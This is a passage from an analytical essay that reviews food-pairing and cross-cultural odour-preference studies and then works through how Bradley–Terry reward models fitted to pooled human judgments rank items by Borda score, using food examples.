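The national and Maharashtrian results are still clearly significant, though they may mostly reflect popularity, but the Mughlai result is not significant. Jain and colleagues noticed that Mughlai recipes were an exception, since the distribution of their scores did not differ clearly from that of random recipes. The finding that all eight regional cuisines are negative is therefore weaker than it looks. The Z-scores in the 2018 study show the direction of a difference but greatly exaggerate its reliability.

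### Compound lists and ingredient names

Varshney and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the chemical data matter. They took 4,133 recipes from 25 English, French, German and Italian sources written between 1300 and 1615. They scored the same real and random recipes twice, once with the handbook data from the 2011 study and once with Volatile Compounds in Food (VCF), a Dutch database with about seven times as many compounds.

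| Compound lists | Real recipes | Random recipes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | 11.26 | 4.54 | +6.72 |
| VCF | 51.42 | 54.17 | −2.75 |

Based on the handbook data, medieval Europe would be a stronger example of positive pairing than any cuisine in the 2011 study, but based on the VCF data its pairing would be negative. The ranking of individual recipes also changes considerably, with a correlation of only 0.54 between their scores from the two datasets.

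The comparison doesn't fully isolate the chemistry, because the researchers matched 157 of the 386 medieval ingredients to the handbook data but 191 to VCF. Much of the difference came from fish. The recipes mention 42 kinds, and the researchers gave all of them VCF's general list for fish. They suggest that this may be the main reason for the conflict. But the fish are among the largest positive contributors in the VCF data, so they should raise the VCF result, which is the negative one. Differences in the chemical data themselves therefore seem the better explanation.

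Singh and Bagler changed both the chemical data and the matching. They took most of their compounds from FlavorDB, a database that combines several others. According to *FlavorGraph* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021), FlavorDB covers 2,254 compounds in 936 ingredients, including bitter and sweet substances as well as scents. The handbook has about half as many compounds. A larger database is not necessarily fairer to every cuisine, because ingredients that chemists have studied more will still have longer lists of compounds.

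The 2018 study also treats 103 prepared foods and mixtures as single ingredients, and gives each the compounds of all its components. Mayonnaise, for example, has the compounds of oil, egg and lemon juice. A recipe with both mayonnaise and egg then contains a pair that shares every compound in egg, even if the cook has no preference for similar flavours. The Indian studies have the same problem when a recipe lists both garam masala and one of the spices in it, such as pepper, cinnamon or clove.

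Singh and Bagler also gave tomato juice, tomato paste and tomato puree separate entries, although their compounds presumably overlap heavily with those of fresh tomato. An Italian sauce made with tomatoes and tomato paste would score high for the same trivial reason as a dish with two kinds of pepper, a problem Palermo and colleagues identified in the 2011 data. This could help explain why Italy, Greece and Spain became positive. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to merge the tomato products and recalculate.

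Missing data are another problem. Jain and colleagues started with 3,330 Indian recipes and discarded 349 because they contained an ingredient with no known list of flavor compounds. Ingredients that chemists have studied least are the most likely to lack a list, so the remaining recipes may be less distinctively Indian than the original collection. For 146 of the 194 ingredients that had lists, the researchers used the 2011 data.

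The source of the recipes may matter too. Ahn and colleagues compared their three websites and found broadly similar results, except for Latin American cuisine. The 2018 study dropped the Korean website and added Food Network, an American one. Its Korean and Chinese recipes therefore come almost entirely from websites for American cooks, who may adapt them to the ingredients sold in American supermarkets. This could partly explain why China's result changed sign, though Japan's and Korea's stayed negative with the same sources.

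These explanations are hard to separate because the 2018 study changed nearly everything at once. Researchers could separate them by scoring both recipe collections with both sets of compound lists, using the 2011 null model throughout. If Italy's result changed sign with the compound lists, the cause would be the chemical data or how ingredients were matched to it. If it changed with the recipes, the cause would be the websites or the selection of dishes.

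### One million pooled recipes

Park and colleagues avoided the problem of regional groups by ignoring them. They used Recipe1M, a collection of about one million recipes, to measure how often each pair of ingredients occurs together. Their measure is based on

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

where p(x) is the fraction of recipes that contain ingredient x and p(x, y) is the fraction that contain both x and y. They rescaled it to run from −1, for ingredients that never occur together, to 1, for ingredients that always do. Zero means that a pair is exactly as common as the popularity of the two ingredients predicts. Unlike a comparison with uniformly random recipes, this measure doesn't confuse popular ingredients with preferred combinations.

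They then looked at ten pairs with high co-occurrence and the ten pairs that share the most compounds. The table shows some of them.

| Pair | Shared compounds | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Oregano and basil | 159 | 0.515 |
| Miso and sake | 4 | 0.507 |
| Anchovy and caper | 2 | 0.415 |
| Apple and strawberry | 189 | 0.021 |
| Cocoa and apple | 167 | −0.178 |

Some popular combinations share many compounds and others share almost none. The ten pairs that share the most compounds have co-occurrence values between −0.178 and 0.117, so cooks combine them about as often as chance would predict. Most of these pairs are closely related foods, such as two fruits. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing many compounds doesn't necessarily make a good pairing.

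This is evidence against a strong universal rule, but it has limits. Park and colleagues picked the ten frequent pairs themselves, and the pairs with the most shared compounds are an extreme group, so the table illustrates the relationship but doesn't measure its overall strength. Only 416 of their 6,653 ingredients had chemical data. Because the data pool different cuisines, a co-occurrence near zero could mean either that cooks everywhere were indifferent to a pair or that one cuisine favoured it and another avoided it.

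### Which results hold up

Positive pairing in the United States has the most support. It appeared in 2011 under four null models and again in 2018 with different compound lists. Palermo and colleagues also built a program from shared compounds, and it clearly beat random guessing only for North America. But these studies are not independent, because Palermo and colleagues used the 2011 recipes, and about 60% of the 2018 recipes came from the two American websites used in 2011. The closer analyses of the 2011 data also suggest that much of the pattern may come from dairy products and near-duplicates.

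The evidence for negative pairing in Japan and Korea is weaker. Both countries showed negative pairing in 2018, as their group did in 2011, but the 2018 comparison mainly measures popularity, and there are few Korean recipes. The reanalysis by Palermo and colleagues is compatible with either negative pairing or no effect in East Asia. For China, India and Southern Europe, the sign depends on the study, so it would be unwise to describe any of them as favouring or avoiding shared compounds.

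Individual ingredients give more consistent results than whole cuisines. Thirteen of the 30 main contributors in the Indian data are also main contributors for North America or East Asia in the 2011 data. Twelve have the same sign in every cuisine where they appear, including milk, butter and cream, which are positive, and tomato, ginger and black pepper, which are negative. The exception is cinnamon, which is slightly positive in East Asia and negative in India. Some of this agreement comes from the Indian study taking most of its compound lists from the 2011 data. Still, it fits the earlier finding that many ingredients play a similar role across cuisines, which differ more in how much they use them.

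Cuisines have characteristic combinations of ingredients, whatever the results for shared compounds. Palermo and colleagues found that programs guessed missing ingredients better when they learned which ingredients occur together in recipes than when they relied on shared compounds. Caprioli and colleagues (2025) also compare cuisines through their networks of ingredient combinations. A system trained on recipes could therefore learn real differences between cuisines. But if shared compounds were its only measure of flavour, it could learn from one dataset that Italian cooks favour similar ingredients and from another that they avoid them, and treat a change in the data as a difference in taste.

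## What recipes and taste tests say about liking across cultures

A recipe records what someone cooked, which depends only partly on what they like. Cooks care about texture as well as flavour, are limited by what they can get, afford and are allowed to eat, and copy one another. To find out what people like, researchers have to ask them to taste or smell something. In these tests, shared compounds have not predicted liking, and people from very different cultures have largely agreed about which smells are pleasant.

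### What else shapes a recipe

In Britain, people serve trout with watercress. Spence (2020), in *Food and beverage flavour pairing*, repeats the suggestion that this began as a convenience, because watercress grows along the chalk streams where people caught the trout. A null model that preserves ingredient popularity accounts for how often a cuisine uses each ingredient, but not for both being available in the same place, so the pair can be more common than expected by chance for reasons unrelated to flavour. Flavour may still play a part, and Spence notes that a popular book on flavours lists trout and watercress among harmonious matches.

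*Computational models for the evolution of world cuisines* (Tuwani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2019) names geography, climate, genes and religion as influences on what people cook. Where a religion forbids pork, the lack of pork recipes isn't evidence that people there would dislike the taste. Similarly, a region may have many lentil dishes because meat is expensive there.

Recipes still carry some information about liking. Sozuer, a researcher at the University of North Carolina's business school, found that people were more likely to try recipes whose ingredients fit together well, and rated them more highly. Ratings are better evidence of liking than the existence of a recipe, but they usually come from people who chose the recipe, so they provide little evidence about people it never attracted.

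### How copying preserves early ingredients

*The Nonequilibrium Nature of Culinary Evolution* (Kinouchi, Diez-Garcia and colleagues, 2008) ranked the ingredients in a French, a British, a Brazilian and a medieval cookbook from most to least used. Usage fell off with rank in nearly the same way in all four, and in three editions of the Brazilian book published between 1946 and 2004. To explain this pattern, Kinouchi and colleagues simulated cooks who learn recipes from other cooks and change a few things, as most cooks do.

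Their copy-and-mutate model works as follows, with the settings that best matched the French book, *Larousse Gastronomique*:

1. Give each ingredient a random "fitness" between 0 and 1, which represents its nutritional value, appearance, flavour, cost and availability combined.
2. Start with 20 recipes of 11 ingredients each.
3. Copy a randomly chosen recipe.
4. Pick a random ingredient in the copy and a random candidate from the pool of available ingredients. If the candidate has the higher fitness, swap it in. Do this four times.
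5. Add the copy to the cookbook and keep the original. Add new ingredients to the pool so that it always holds three for every recipe.
6. Repeat from step 3 until there are 1,200 recipes.

An ingredient with a fitness of only 0.2 can persist if it happens to be in one of the first recipes. Each attempted swap has a 1 in 11 chance of picking it, and the candidate then has an 80% chance of being fitter, so the ingredient remains after all four attempts about 74% of the time. The original recipe also stays in the book, so the number of recipes with this ingredient never falls. If it starts in 4 of the first 20 recipes, it will be in about 80 of the final 1,200 on average. An ingredient with a fitness of 0.95 that joins the pool when the book is half finished will be in an average of only about one recipe.

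Kinouchi and colleagues compare this to the founder effect in biology, in which a small founding population passes on its peculiarities, and they call some early ingredients frozen "cultural" accidents. Better ingredients do spread, but very slowly. The gap between the cuisine's average fitness and the maximum shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many steps. Physics World's *Fitting food for physics* gives chayote, an edible plant, as an example of the idiosyncratic ingredients that the model would preserve.

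Fitness still matters in the model. When Kinouchi and colleagues removed it, the founding ingredients stayed far too common and the simulation no longer matched the cookbooks. Most top-ranked ingredients in the full model have high fitness, although a few founding ingredients rank highly without it. But fitness includes cost and availability, so a high-fitness ingredient may be popular because it is cheap.

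The match to real cookbooks is modest evidence that cuisines developed this way. The model reproduces how unevenly cooks use ingredients but doesn't predict which ones they use, and similar curves appear in many other social systems. Tuwani and colleagues ran a harder test with 158,544 recipes from 25 regions, which also required the simulation to reproduce how unevenly cooks use combinations of ingredients. Versions of the copying model succeeded, while a model that assembled every recipe from scratch failed. But the from-scratch model was easy to beat because, like the equal-chance random recipes in the pairing studies, it didn't account for ingredient popularity.

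A version of the copying model came close to India's low shared-compound score in simulation, so copying can give a cuisine a distinctive score even if none of its cooks cares about shared compounds. A system trained on the recipes would learn the accidents of a cuisine's history along with the tastes of its cooks.

### Do shared compounds predict liking?

The food pairing hypothesis is about taste, so the obvious test is to give people some combinations that share many compounds and others that share few. Wender Bredie, a professor of sensory science, and Ditte Hartvig, a PhD student, did this with smells and presented the results at a seminar in Copenhagen. According to Khymos' *Copenhagen MG seminar*, a blog post from 2011, they combined 19 food odours into 53 pairs. A panel rated each pair for pleasantness, intensity, complexity, harmony and novelty. They then used VCF, the larger of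 the two sources that Varshney and colleagues used for medieval recipes, to look up how many volatile compounds the paired foods share.

Pleasantness did not correlate with the number of shared compounds. The panel liked lemon peel with butter and cinnamon with apple. It disliked garlic with cacao and caviar with blue cheese. Chefs had helped make the hypothesis famous by pairing chocolate with caviar and with blue cheese.

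Bredie, Hartvig and four colleagues appear to have published this work in 2015 as *Flavour pairing of foods*, through the European Sensory Network. Spence cites it as evidence against the hypothesis.

With 53 mixtures, a correlation weaker than about 0.27 would not be statistically significant. The test is therefore evidence against a strong rule, but it could have missed a weak tendency. Smelling also differs from eating because a smell has no salt, fat or texture. Bredie wanted more elaborate studies, including some with weaker odours.

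Spence lists two other tests that failed to support the hypothesis, by Kort and colleagues in 2010 and by Traynor and colleagues in 2013. In the first, chocolate and tomato, whose aromas overlap by 43%, tasted no better to untrained tasters than cauliflower and pear, whose aromas don't overlap. Spence calls the hypothesis "now-discredited" and concludes that it doesn't predict good combinations significantly better than chance.

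That verdict seems right for the hypothesis as a general rule, though it rests on few experiments. Spence argues that it doesn't undermine the statistical study of recipes, which concerns a different question. Cooks in one country could combine ingredients that share compounds more often than chance, even if the shared compounds don't make anyone enjoy a dish more. Spence also calls the differences between cuisines robust, which is too strong given how many of them change sign between studies.

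One likely reason for the failure is that nobody can smell many of the counted compounds. Spence (2021), in *What Is the Relationship between the Presence of Volatile Organic Compounds*, reports that wine or coffee may contain 600 to 1,200 volatile compounds. But François Benzi, who helped start the food pairing hypothesis, estimates that only 30 to 40 of a food's compounds typically contribute to its flavour. So two foods could share a hundred compounds but no noticeable smell.

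The compounds that people can smell don't determine flavour on their own. In an experiment that Spence describes, people chewed mint gum while researchers measured the mint compound in their noses. Its concentration stayed high for several minutes, but the taste of mint faded as the sugar ran out.

Habit and expectation also affect liking. In *What makes foods and flavours fit?* (van Bergen, Ushiama and colleagues, 2022), 177 Dutch consumers tasted vanilla ice cream and chocolate custard, each with coffee, soy sauce or fish sauce. They liked coffee best and fish sauce least. Some knew what they were about to taste and others did not. Identifying the added flavour made people like the familiar coffee combinations more and the unusual ones less, although the size of the effect depended on whether they identified it before or after tasting.

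Some Asian cuisines use soy sauce in cakes and desserts, and the researchers thought it went well with both foods. The next step would be to repeat the experiment where such desserts are common. If tasters there preferred soy sauce to coffee, this would be direct evidence that cultures disagree about a combination. We can't tell from the Dutch results alone whether the tasters' culture mattered or whether people everywhere would dislike salty ice cream.

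### Smells that nine cultures ranked

Researchers have compared cultures directly with single smells, which are easier to standardise than dishes. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested 225 people from nine cultures. They included hunter-gatherers in the rainforest, farmers in the South American highlands, and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each person smelled ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and lined them up from most to least pleasant. Ranking avoided numerical scales, which some of the groups don't normally use.

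The researchers then divided the variation in the rankings into three parts. A person's rank for an odour can be written as

rank = odour's overall average + culture's departure from that average + person's departure from their culture

The variance of the ranks is their average squared distance from the mean. The odour's identity explained 41% of it, culture 6% and individuals 54% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Ranks from 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, so a culture's average rank for an odour typically differed from the overall average by about 0.7 places, and a person's rank for it typically differed from their own culture's average by about 2.1 places. The 2.1 includes noise as well as stable differences in taste.

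Two controls make the 6% easier to interpret. In the first, Arshamian and colleagues swapped the odour labels, using the same swaps for everyone in a culture but different swaps for each culture. This simulated cultures with unrelated tastes, and culture then explained 41% of the variance, so the method could have detected a large effect. In the second, they assigned people to cultures at random, and culture still explained 2%, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. The real effect of culture is therefore probably closer to 4% than to 6%.

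The researchers also measured how much pairs of people agreed, using Kendall's tau. It averaged 0.32 for two people from the same culture and 0.28 for two people from different cultures. This means that two people from the same culture put any two odours in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with about 64% for people from different cultures and 50% by chance. Knowing that two people share a culture therefore helps very little in predicting whether they will agree.

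The average rankings of different cultures agree much more closely than the rankings of individuals do, with a correlation of 0.82. This is consistent with the weak agreement between individuals, because averaging cancels most of their differences. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that most people have the same preferences.

Arshamian and colleagues also tested whether preferences from one culture could predict those of the others. They trained a program on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules to predict pleasantness from chemical structure. The program then ranked the ten test odours, whose ratings were not in its training data. In every culture, its ranking matched people's rankings better than the ranking of a randomly chosen member of that culture did.

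This is impressive for a program trained on one city, but the comparison favours it because the program predicts an average, while a random person has quirks and makes mistakes. Comparing the program with the average ranking of each person's own culture would have been a harder test.

The choice of odours also affects the percentages. The researchers picked ten that the New Yorkers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. Ten odours of similar pleasantness would probably have lowered the 41% and raised the percentages for individuals and culture. The results therefore show wide agreement about clearly good and bad smells, but they are weaker evidence about choices between several good ones, which cooks often have to make. Culture can matter much more for other judgments. The researchers cite an estimate that it accounts for up to half the variance in judgments of how attractive a face is.

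### Later studies with more people and with ratings

Two later studies asked for ratings instead of rankings, so they could also measure differences in how much people liked the smells overall. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) tested people in 16 regions, nearly all in a single city per country. Each person rated eight odours on 12 scales, such as pleasant, intense and edible. Region explained 9.6% of the variation in people's overall profiles, compared with 1.1% for age and 0.3% for gender. It explained 17% of the variation in intensity ratings and 8% in pleasantness ratings.

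The 8% measures something different from the 6% in the ranking study, though the figures are close. Drnovsek and colleagues first subtracted each odour's average rating from a person's rating, then averaged the differences over all eight odours. The result shows whether someone rates smells as more pleasant than other people do, regardless of which smells they prefer. A region could therefore stand out because its people use the upper end of the scale. This couldn't happen in the ranking study, where everyone had to use each rank once. Drnovsek and colleagues also measured how differently each person rated every pair of odours. This second measure does reflect differences between particular smells, and region explained 8.2% of its variation.

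In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) asked 394 people to rate 11 odours, most of them from food. The participants were Hadza from Tanzania (some of whom live by hunting and gathering), Dani farmers from the highlands of New Guinea, Pakistanis from around Lahore, and Scots from Stirling. The order of the average ratings was similar across cultures, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, but the ratings themselves differed significantly. Fish came last in all four cultures, but its average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was 48.5 among the Hadza and only 14 among the Pakistanis.

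The Hadza average for the smell of fish is misleading on its own because it is near the middle, yet most people either liked or disliked the smell. To keep the task simple, the researchers gave the Hadza only three possible answers, which they later converted to 0, 50 and 100. For those values to produce the published average and standard deviation, about 44% of the Hadza must have liked the smell and 47% disliked it, with only about 9% unsure.

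Kowal and colleagues suggest that the Hadza who live closer to a lake may eat fish more often, but they didn't measure anyone's diet. The different scales also make the ratings harder to compare. A Scot who mildly disliked a smell could choose the second-lowest of five answers, worth 25, while a Hadza with the same opinion had to choose between 0 and 50. The order of the smells within each culture is therefore more reliable than differences between cultures in how high the ratings were.

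People also tended to like the smells they said they knew. Familiarity explained 13.5% of the variance in pleasantness, and the link was stronger in some cultures than in others. This fits the idea that people come to like the foods they grow up with, but people may also seek out and remember smells they already enjoy. Kowal and colleagues had expected people's ratings to vary more with age, as they accumulated different experiences, but found no such trend between early childhood and adulthood. This may be because culture matters little, or because children learn their culture's preferences before the age of three.

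### How cuisines can differ when people like the same smells

The odour studies and the recipe studies do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. A simple formula for how much someone likes two ingredients together is

liking(i, j) = a_i + a_j + b_ij

Here a_i is how much the person likes ingredient i on its own, and b_ij is how much better or worse ingredients i and j are together than you would expect from each alone. The odour studies measure something close to a, while the food pairing hypothesis is a claim about b. Kinouchi and colleagues note that their model could include terms like b, which would make an ingredient's fitness depend on the rest of the recipe, but they didn't use them.

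Suppose people in two cultures all give vanilla 3 points on its own, coffee 2 and soy sauce 1. In the first culture, b is +1 for vanilla with coffee and −3 for vanilla with soy sauce, so the combinations score 6 and 1. In the second, b is 0 for vanilla with coffee and +2 for vanilla with soy sauce, so they score 5 and 6. The two cultures rank the single flavours in the same order but prefer different combinations.

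Experience could produce such differences in b. Spence's 2020 review cites evidence that people find conventional combinations more pleasant, probably because they have met them before. Experience may even change what people perceive. Many people say vanilla smells sweet, although sweetness is a taste, and a common explanation is that they have often eaten vanilla with sugar. But the evidence for this kind of learning is mixed. In a more recent experiment, people chewed gum with a new aroma and sugar for five days, and the aroma smelled no sweeter to them afterwards.

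If people learn to like what their cuisine combines, recipes partly cause their preferences. A cuisine might have adopted a combination because both ingredients grew nearby, and people might now prefer it because they grew up eating it. The preference would be real despite its accidental origin, and a score that ignored it would serve them badly.

But cuisines can also differ when a and b are the same everywhere. Two copy-and-mutate simulations with identical fitness values but different starting recipes would preserve different founding ingredients. Differences in climate or price would make the cuisines differ further. People from either culture might like the other's dishes just as much as their own if they tried them, and a single score could then predict everyone's liking well. We can't distinguish this case from one in which b differs between cultures using recipes alone, because both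 produce different combinations of ingredients.

### Differences within a culture

Ana and Ben, who disagree about potato gratin and beef with ginger, could easily come from the same culture. In the ranking study, a single worldwide order of the ten odours leaves about 60% of the variance unexplained. Using a separate order for each culture explains only about a tenth of that 60%, partly by chance. The rest is individual taste or noise, which a person's culture can't predict.

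Some of these individual differences are genetic. Spence's 2021 review gives the example of androstenone, a compound found in the meat of some male pigs. About half of people can't smell it, 35% say it smells of stale sweat and urine, and the remaining 15% or so describe it as sweet, musky or woody. Coriander leaf tastes soapy to some people and pleasantly herby to others. A country's average rating would describe few of its inhabitants well.

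A culture may also lack any shared preference. The Maniq, a hunter-gatherer group in the ranking study, agreed less with the other cultures than any other group did, but they also agreed very little with one another. A separate test indicated that they had understood the task. Their low agreement with other cultures therefore doesn't show that they share unusual tastes, and giving them their own ranking would do little to represent them.

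These results come from single odours, and culture could matter much more for combinations, where learning and custom can have more influence. To test this, researchers could have people from several cultures taste the same pairs of foods, each more than once. The repeated tastings would separate noise from stable individual taste. Researchers could then divide the remaining variance among the pairs, the cultures and the individuals, as in the ranking study. The same design could be used to study people who judge AI responses, who may also disagree as much within a country as between countries.

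## What one score fitted to pooled judgments computes

The taste tests don't show whether people from different cultures want different combinations of ingredients. If they do, and developers pool their judgments, a reward model's scores will depend on how many judgments came from each culture as well as on what its people like. If there are more than two items to rank, the scores will also depend on which other items the judges saw. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry model, so more data would not remove them.

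### Two groups and two dishes

Suppose judges compare a dish whose ingredients share many flavour compounds with one whose ingredients share few. Judges in group A prefer the high-overlap dish with probability 0.88, and judges in group B with probability 0.12. These numbers are made up for illustration. The odour studies found much smaller differences between cultures, but a large difference makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

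Suppose the two groups supply judgments in the same ratio as the North American and East Asian recipes of the 2011 study, 94.3% to 5.7%. The high-overlap dish's share of the pooled judgments is then

0.943 × 0.88 + 0.057 × 0.12 = 0.837

Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry formula 1/(1 + exp(−x)), p for the share of judgments that favour the high-overlap dish, and Δ for its score minus the other dish's score. Developers fit Δ by minimising the average loss:

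loss(Δ) = −p × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−Δ)

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share. Solving σ(Δ) = p gives

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) state this result in *Differential Voting* and call it classical. In the example, the fitted gap is ln(0.837/0.163), or 1.64.

Fitting the model to each group separately would give a gap of 1.99 for group A and −1.99 for group B. Pooling averages the groups' probabilities rather than their scores, so the pooled gap differs from 1.77, the weighted average of these two gaps. The table shows how the pooled gap changes with group B's share of the judgments while everyone's tastes stay the same.

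| Group B's share of judgments | Judgments favouring the high-overlap dish | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | 1.99 |
| 5.7% | 83.7% | 1.64 |
| 25% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 94.3% | 16.3% | −1.64 |

At equal shares the gap is zero, although nobody is indifferent. As with Ana and Ben, equal scores are wrong about everyone.

Developers can check a reward model by counting how often the judge chose the item with the higher score. With the 2011 shares, the model matches 84% of the pooled judgments, including 88% of group A's but only 12% of group B's. A model given each judge's group would match 88% of the judgments in both groups, and so 88% overall. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would see 84% where the best possible result is 88%, and would have little reason to suspect that the model was wrong about nearly nine in ten of group B's judgments.

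Training then amplifies the gap. Suppose β is again 5 and the system starts out equally likely to suggest either dish. A gap of 1.64 then makes it suggest the high-overlap dish more than 3,500 times as often as the other. If the developers had recruited equal shares, with nothing else changed, the system would suggest both dishes equally often.

Reading the gap as a measure of quality requires further assumptions. In one version, set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each response has a single true value, and each judge adds a personal bias to it. If the differences between a judge's biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, these assumptions give the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, the biases instead cluster around two values, one for each group, but the model still matches the pooled 83.7% exactly.

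### Why the fit ranks items by Borda score

A score fitted to judgments of a single pair is higher for whichever item most of the judgments favour. An and colleagues stress that a fit to many pairs need not follow the majority. It ranks the items by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the item to a randomly drawn alternative.

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. In the usual version, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows how to convert between this count and one based on pairwise comparisons, and the two always produce the same winners.

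The theorem assumes idealised conditions. Randomly drawn people make unlimited judgments, comparing every pair of the n items equally often. The fit is unrestricted, meaning that each item can take any score regardless of the others.

1. Write p_ij for the share of people who prefer item i to item j, and r_i for the score of item i. The loss, added up over all pairs in both orders, is L = −Σ p_ij × ln σ(r_i − r_j).

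2. If r_i rises slightly, L changes at the rate Σ [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij], where the sum covers every item j other than i. At the minimum this rate is zero, so Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ p_ij. In other words, the model's predicted win rate for each item, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual one. The actual one is the item's Borda score B_i, so the right-hand side is (n − 1) × B_i.

3. Add one half to both sides. Since σ(0) is one half, this amounts to adding a comparison of item i with itself on the left. The left-hand side is now F(r_i), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r_k) and the sum covers all n items. So F(r_i) = (n − 1) × B_i + 1/2.

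4. F is the same function for every item, and it rises as t rises. An item with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda score, and the reverse is also true.

Without the third step, the sums for two items would cover slightly different sets of opponents and be harder to compare. The theorem concerns only the order of the items. The gaps between the fitted scores also depend on the Borda scores, but not in direct proportion.

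Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Zermelo's 1929 work, and report that Bradley and Terry, and later Lester Ford, rediscovered it independently. Those earlier writers assumed that the preferences really came from a Bradley–Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the closest earlier statement of the full theorem is in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009).

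In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to hidden context. Here p_ij is an average over that context, which could be the judge's culture, the day of the week, or whether the developers asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. They also count a judge's random errors as hidden context, so the theorem covers both noise and different tastes. The same percentages give the same ranking whichever of the two produced them.

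They also proved the result for a fit with a penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a multiple of t to F(t), and the sum still rises with t, so the fourth step still works. This version is useful because a fit without a penalty sometimes has no solution.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then checked the theorem in a small simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number in half of the cases and nothing in the other half, so its average value was still its own number. The average value rises steadily, but the Borda score drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because options from that point up are worth nothing half the time and then lose to most others. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

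Real reward models are further from the idealised conditions. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, and each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In the data for a typical reward model, each response appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, so developers train one network to predict scores from the text. Changing the score of one response then also changes the scores of similar ones. Such a network approximates the Borda ranking if it is flexible enough and sees many similar responses. A more constrained network can deviate from that ranking, even on pairs where everyone agrees.

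### Four dishes and a compromise

A hypothetical example with four dishes shows how the Borda score differs from a majority vote. H's ingredients share many flavour compounds, M's share a moderate number, and L's share few. D is a duller version of M. 55% of people rank the dishes H, M, D, L, and 45% rank them L, M, D, H. Everyone answers consistently with their ranking. Each row of the table gives the percentage of people who prefer one dish to each of the others, followed by that dish's Borda score and fitted Bradley–Terry score.

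| Dish | Over H | Over M | Over D | Over L | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| M | 45% | – | 100% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| D | 45% | 0% | – | 55% | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| L | 45% | 45% | 45% | – | 0.45 | −0.16 |

M wins even though a majority prefers H to every other dish. The usual way of counting gives the same result, because M gets two points out of a possible three from everyone, while H gets three points from 55% of people and none from the rest, for an average of 1.65.

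The fitted scores predict that 59% of people prefer M to H, 74% prefer M to D, and 67% prefer M to L. The true figures are 45%, 100% and 55%, so the first prediction gets the majority preference wrong. Both sets of figures average 67%, as the second step of the proof requires. The model has too few scores to match all six pairs, so it matches each dish's average across its three comparisons.

A developer with enough comparisons of several pairs could see these errors without a record of who made each comparison, which isn't possible with only one pair. But the developer couldn't identify the cause from the errors alone, because one person who judged different pairs by different standards could also produce them.

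Everyone ranks M second, which may be a good reason to serve it, since H would give 45% of people the dish they like least. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. The traditional complaint is that it favours bland candidates over ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* suggests that this tendency could help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", which people might otherwise attribute entirely to deliberate safety training. That explanation is a prediction from the theorem, not a measurement, and a cautious style could have other causes.

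D's influence on the result is harder to defend. Everyone prefers M to D, so nobody would choose D if M were available. But if the judges never see D, the Borda scores become 0.55 for H, 0.50 for M and 0.45 for L, and H wins.

Adding D changes the order of H and M, without changing anyone's preference between them, because it changes how many places apart some people rank them. The 55% always rank H one place above M. The 45% rank M two places above H when D is between them, but only one place above when D is absent. With D, M is ahead by 0.45 × 2 to 0.55 × 1. Without D, H is ahead by 0.55 to 0.45.

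Some theorists think a voting rule should respond to D in this way. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a rule should be allowed to consider how strongly people prefer one option to another. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains that Maskin's proposed condition lets a rule consider how many candidates a voter places between two others.

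*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery (2025)* gives a smaller example of the same kind. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so the Borda rule picks red, although three of the five people like blue best. If green, which everyone ranks below red, is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two.

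The ranking also depends on how often D appears. As Halpern and colleagues state it, the theorem allows some candidates to be more common than others, and the random alternative in the Borda score is then more likely to be a common one. If H, M and L are equally common, M overtakes H once D makes up more than about 7% of the dishes that judges see. A reward model's candidates are usually responses from the language model that developers are about to train. The reward model's scores for good responses therefore depend partly on how many poor responses the language model produced and on who disliked them.

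Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule can give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer D to M, M's Borda score would fall to 0.48 and their favourite, H, would win with 0.55. But if they went further and ranked M last, L would win with 0.63, and they would get the dish they like least. To gain reliably, they would need to know roughly how everyone else would answer.

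### Majority-vote labels

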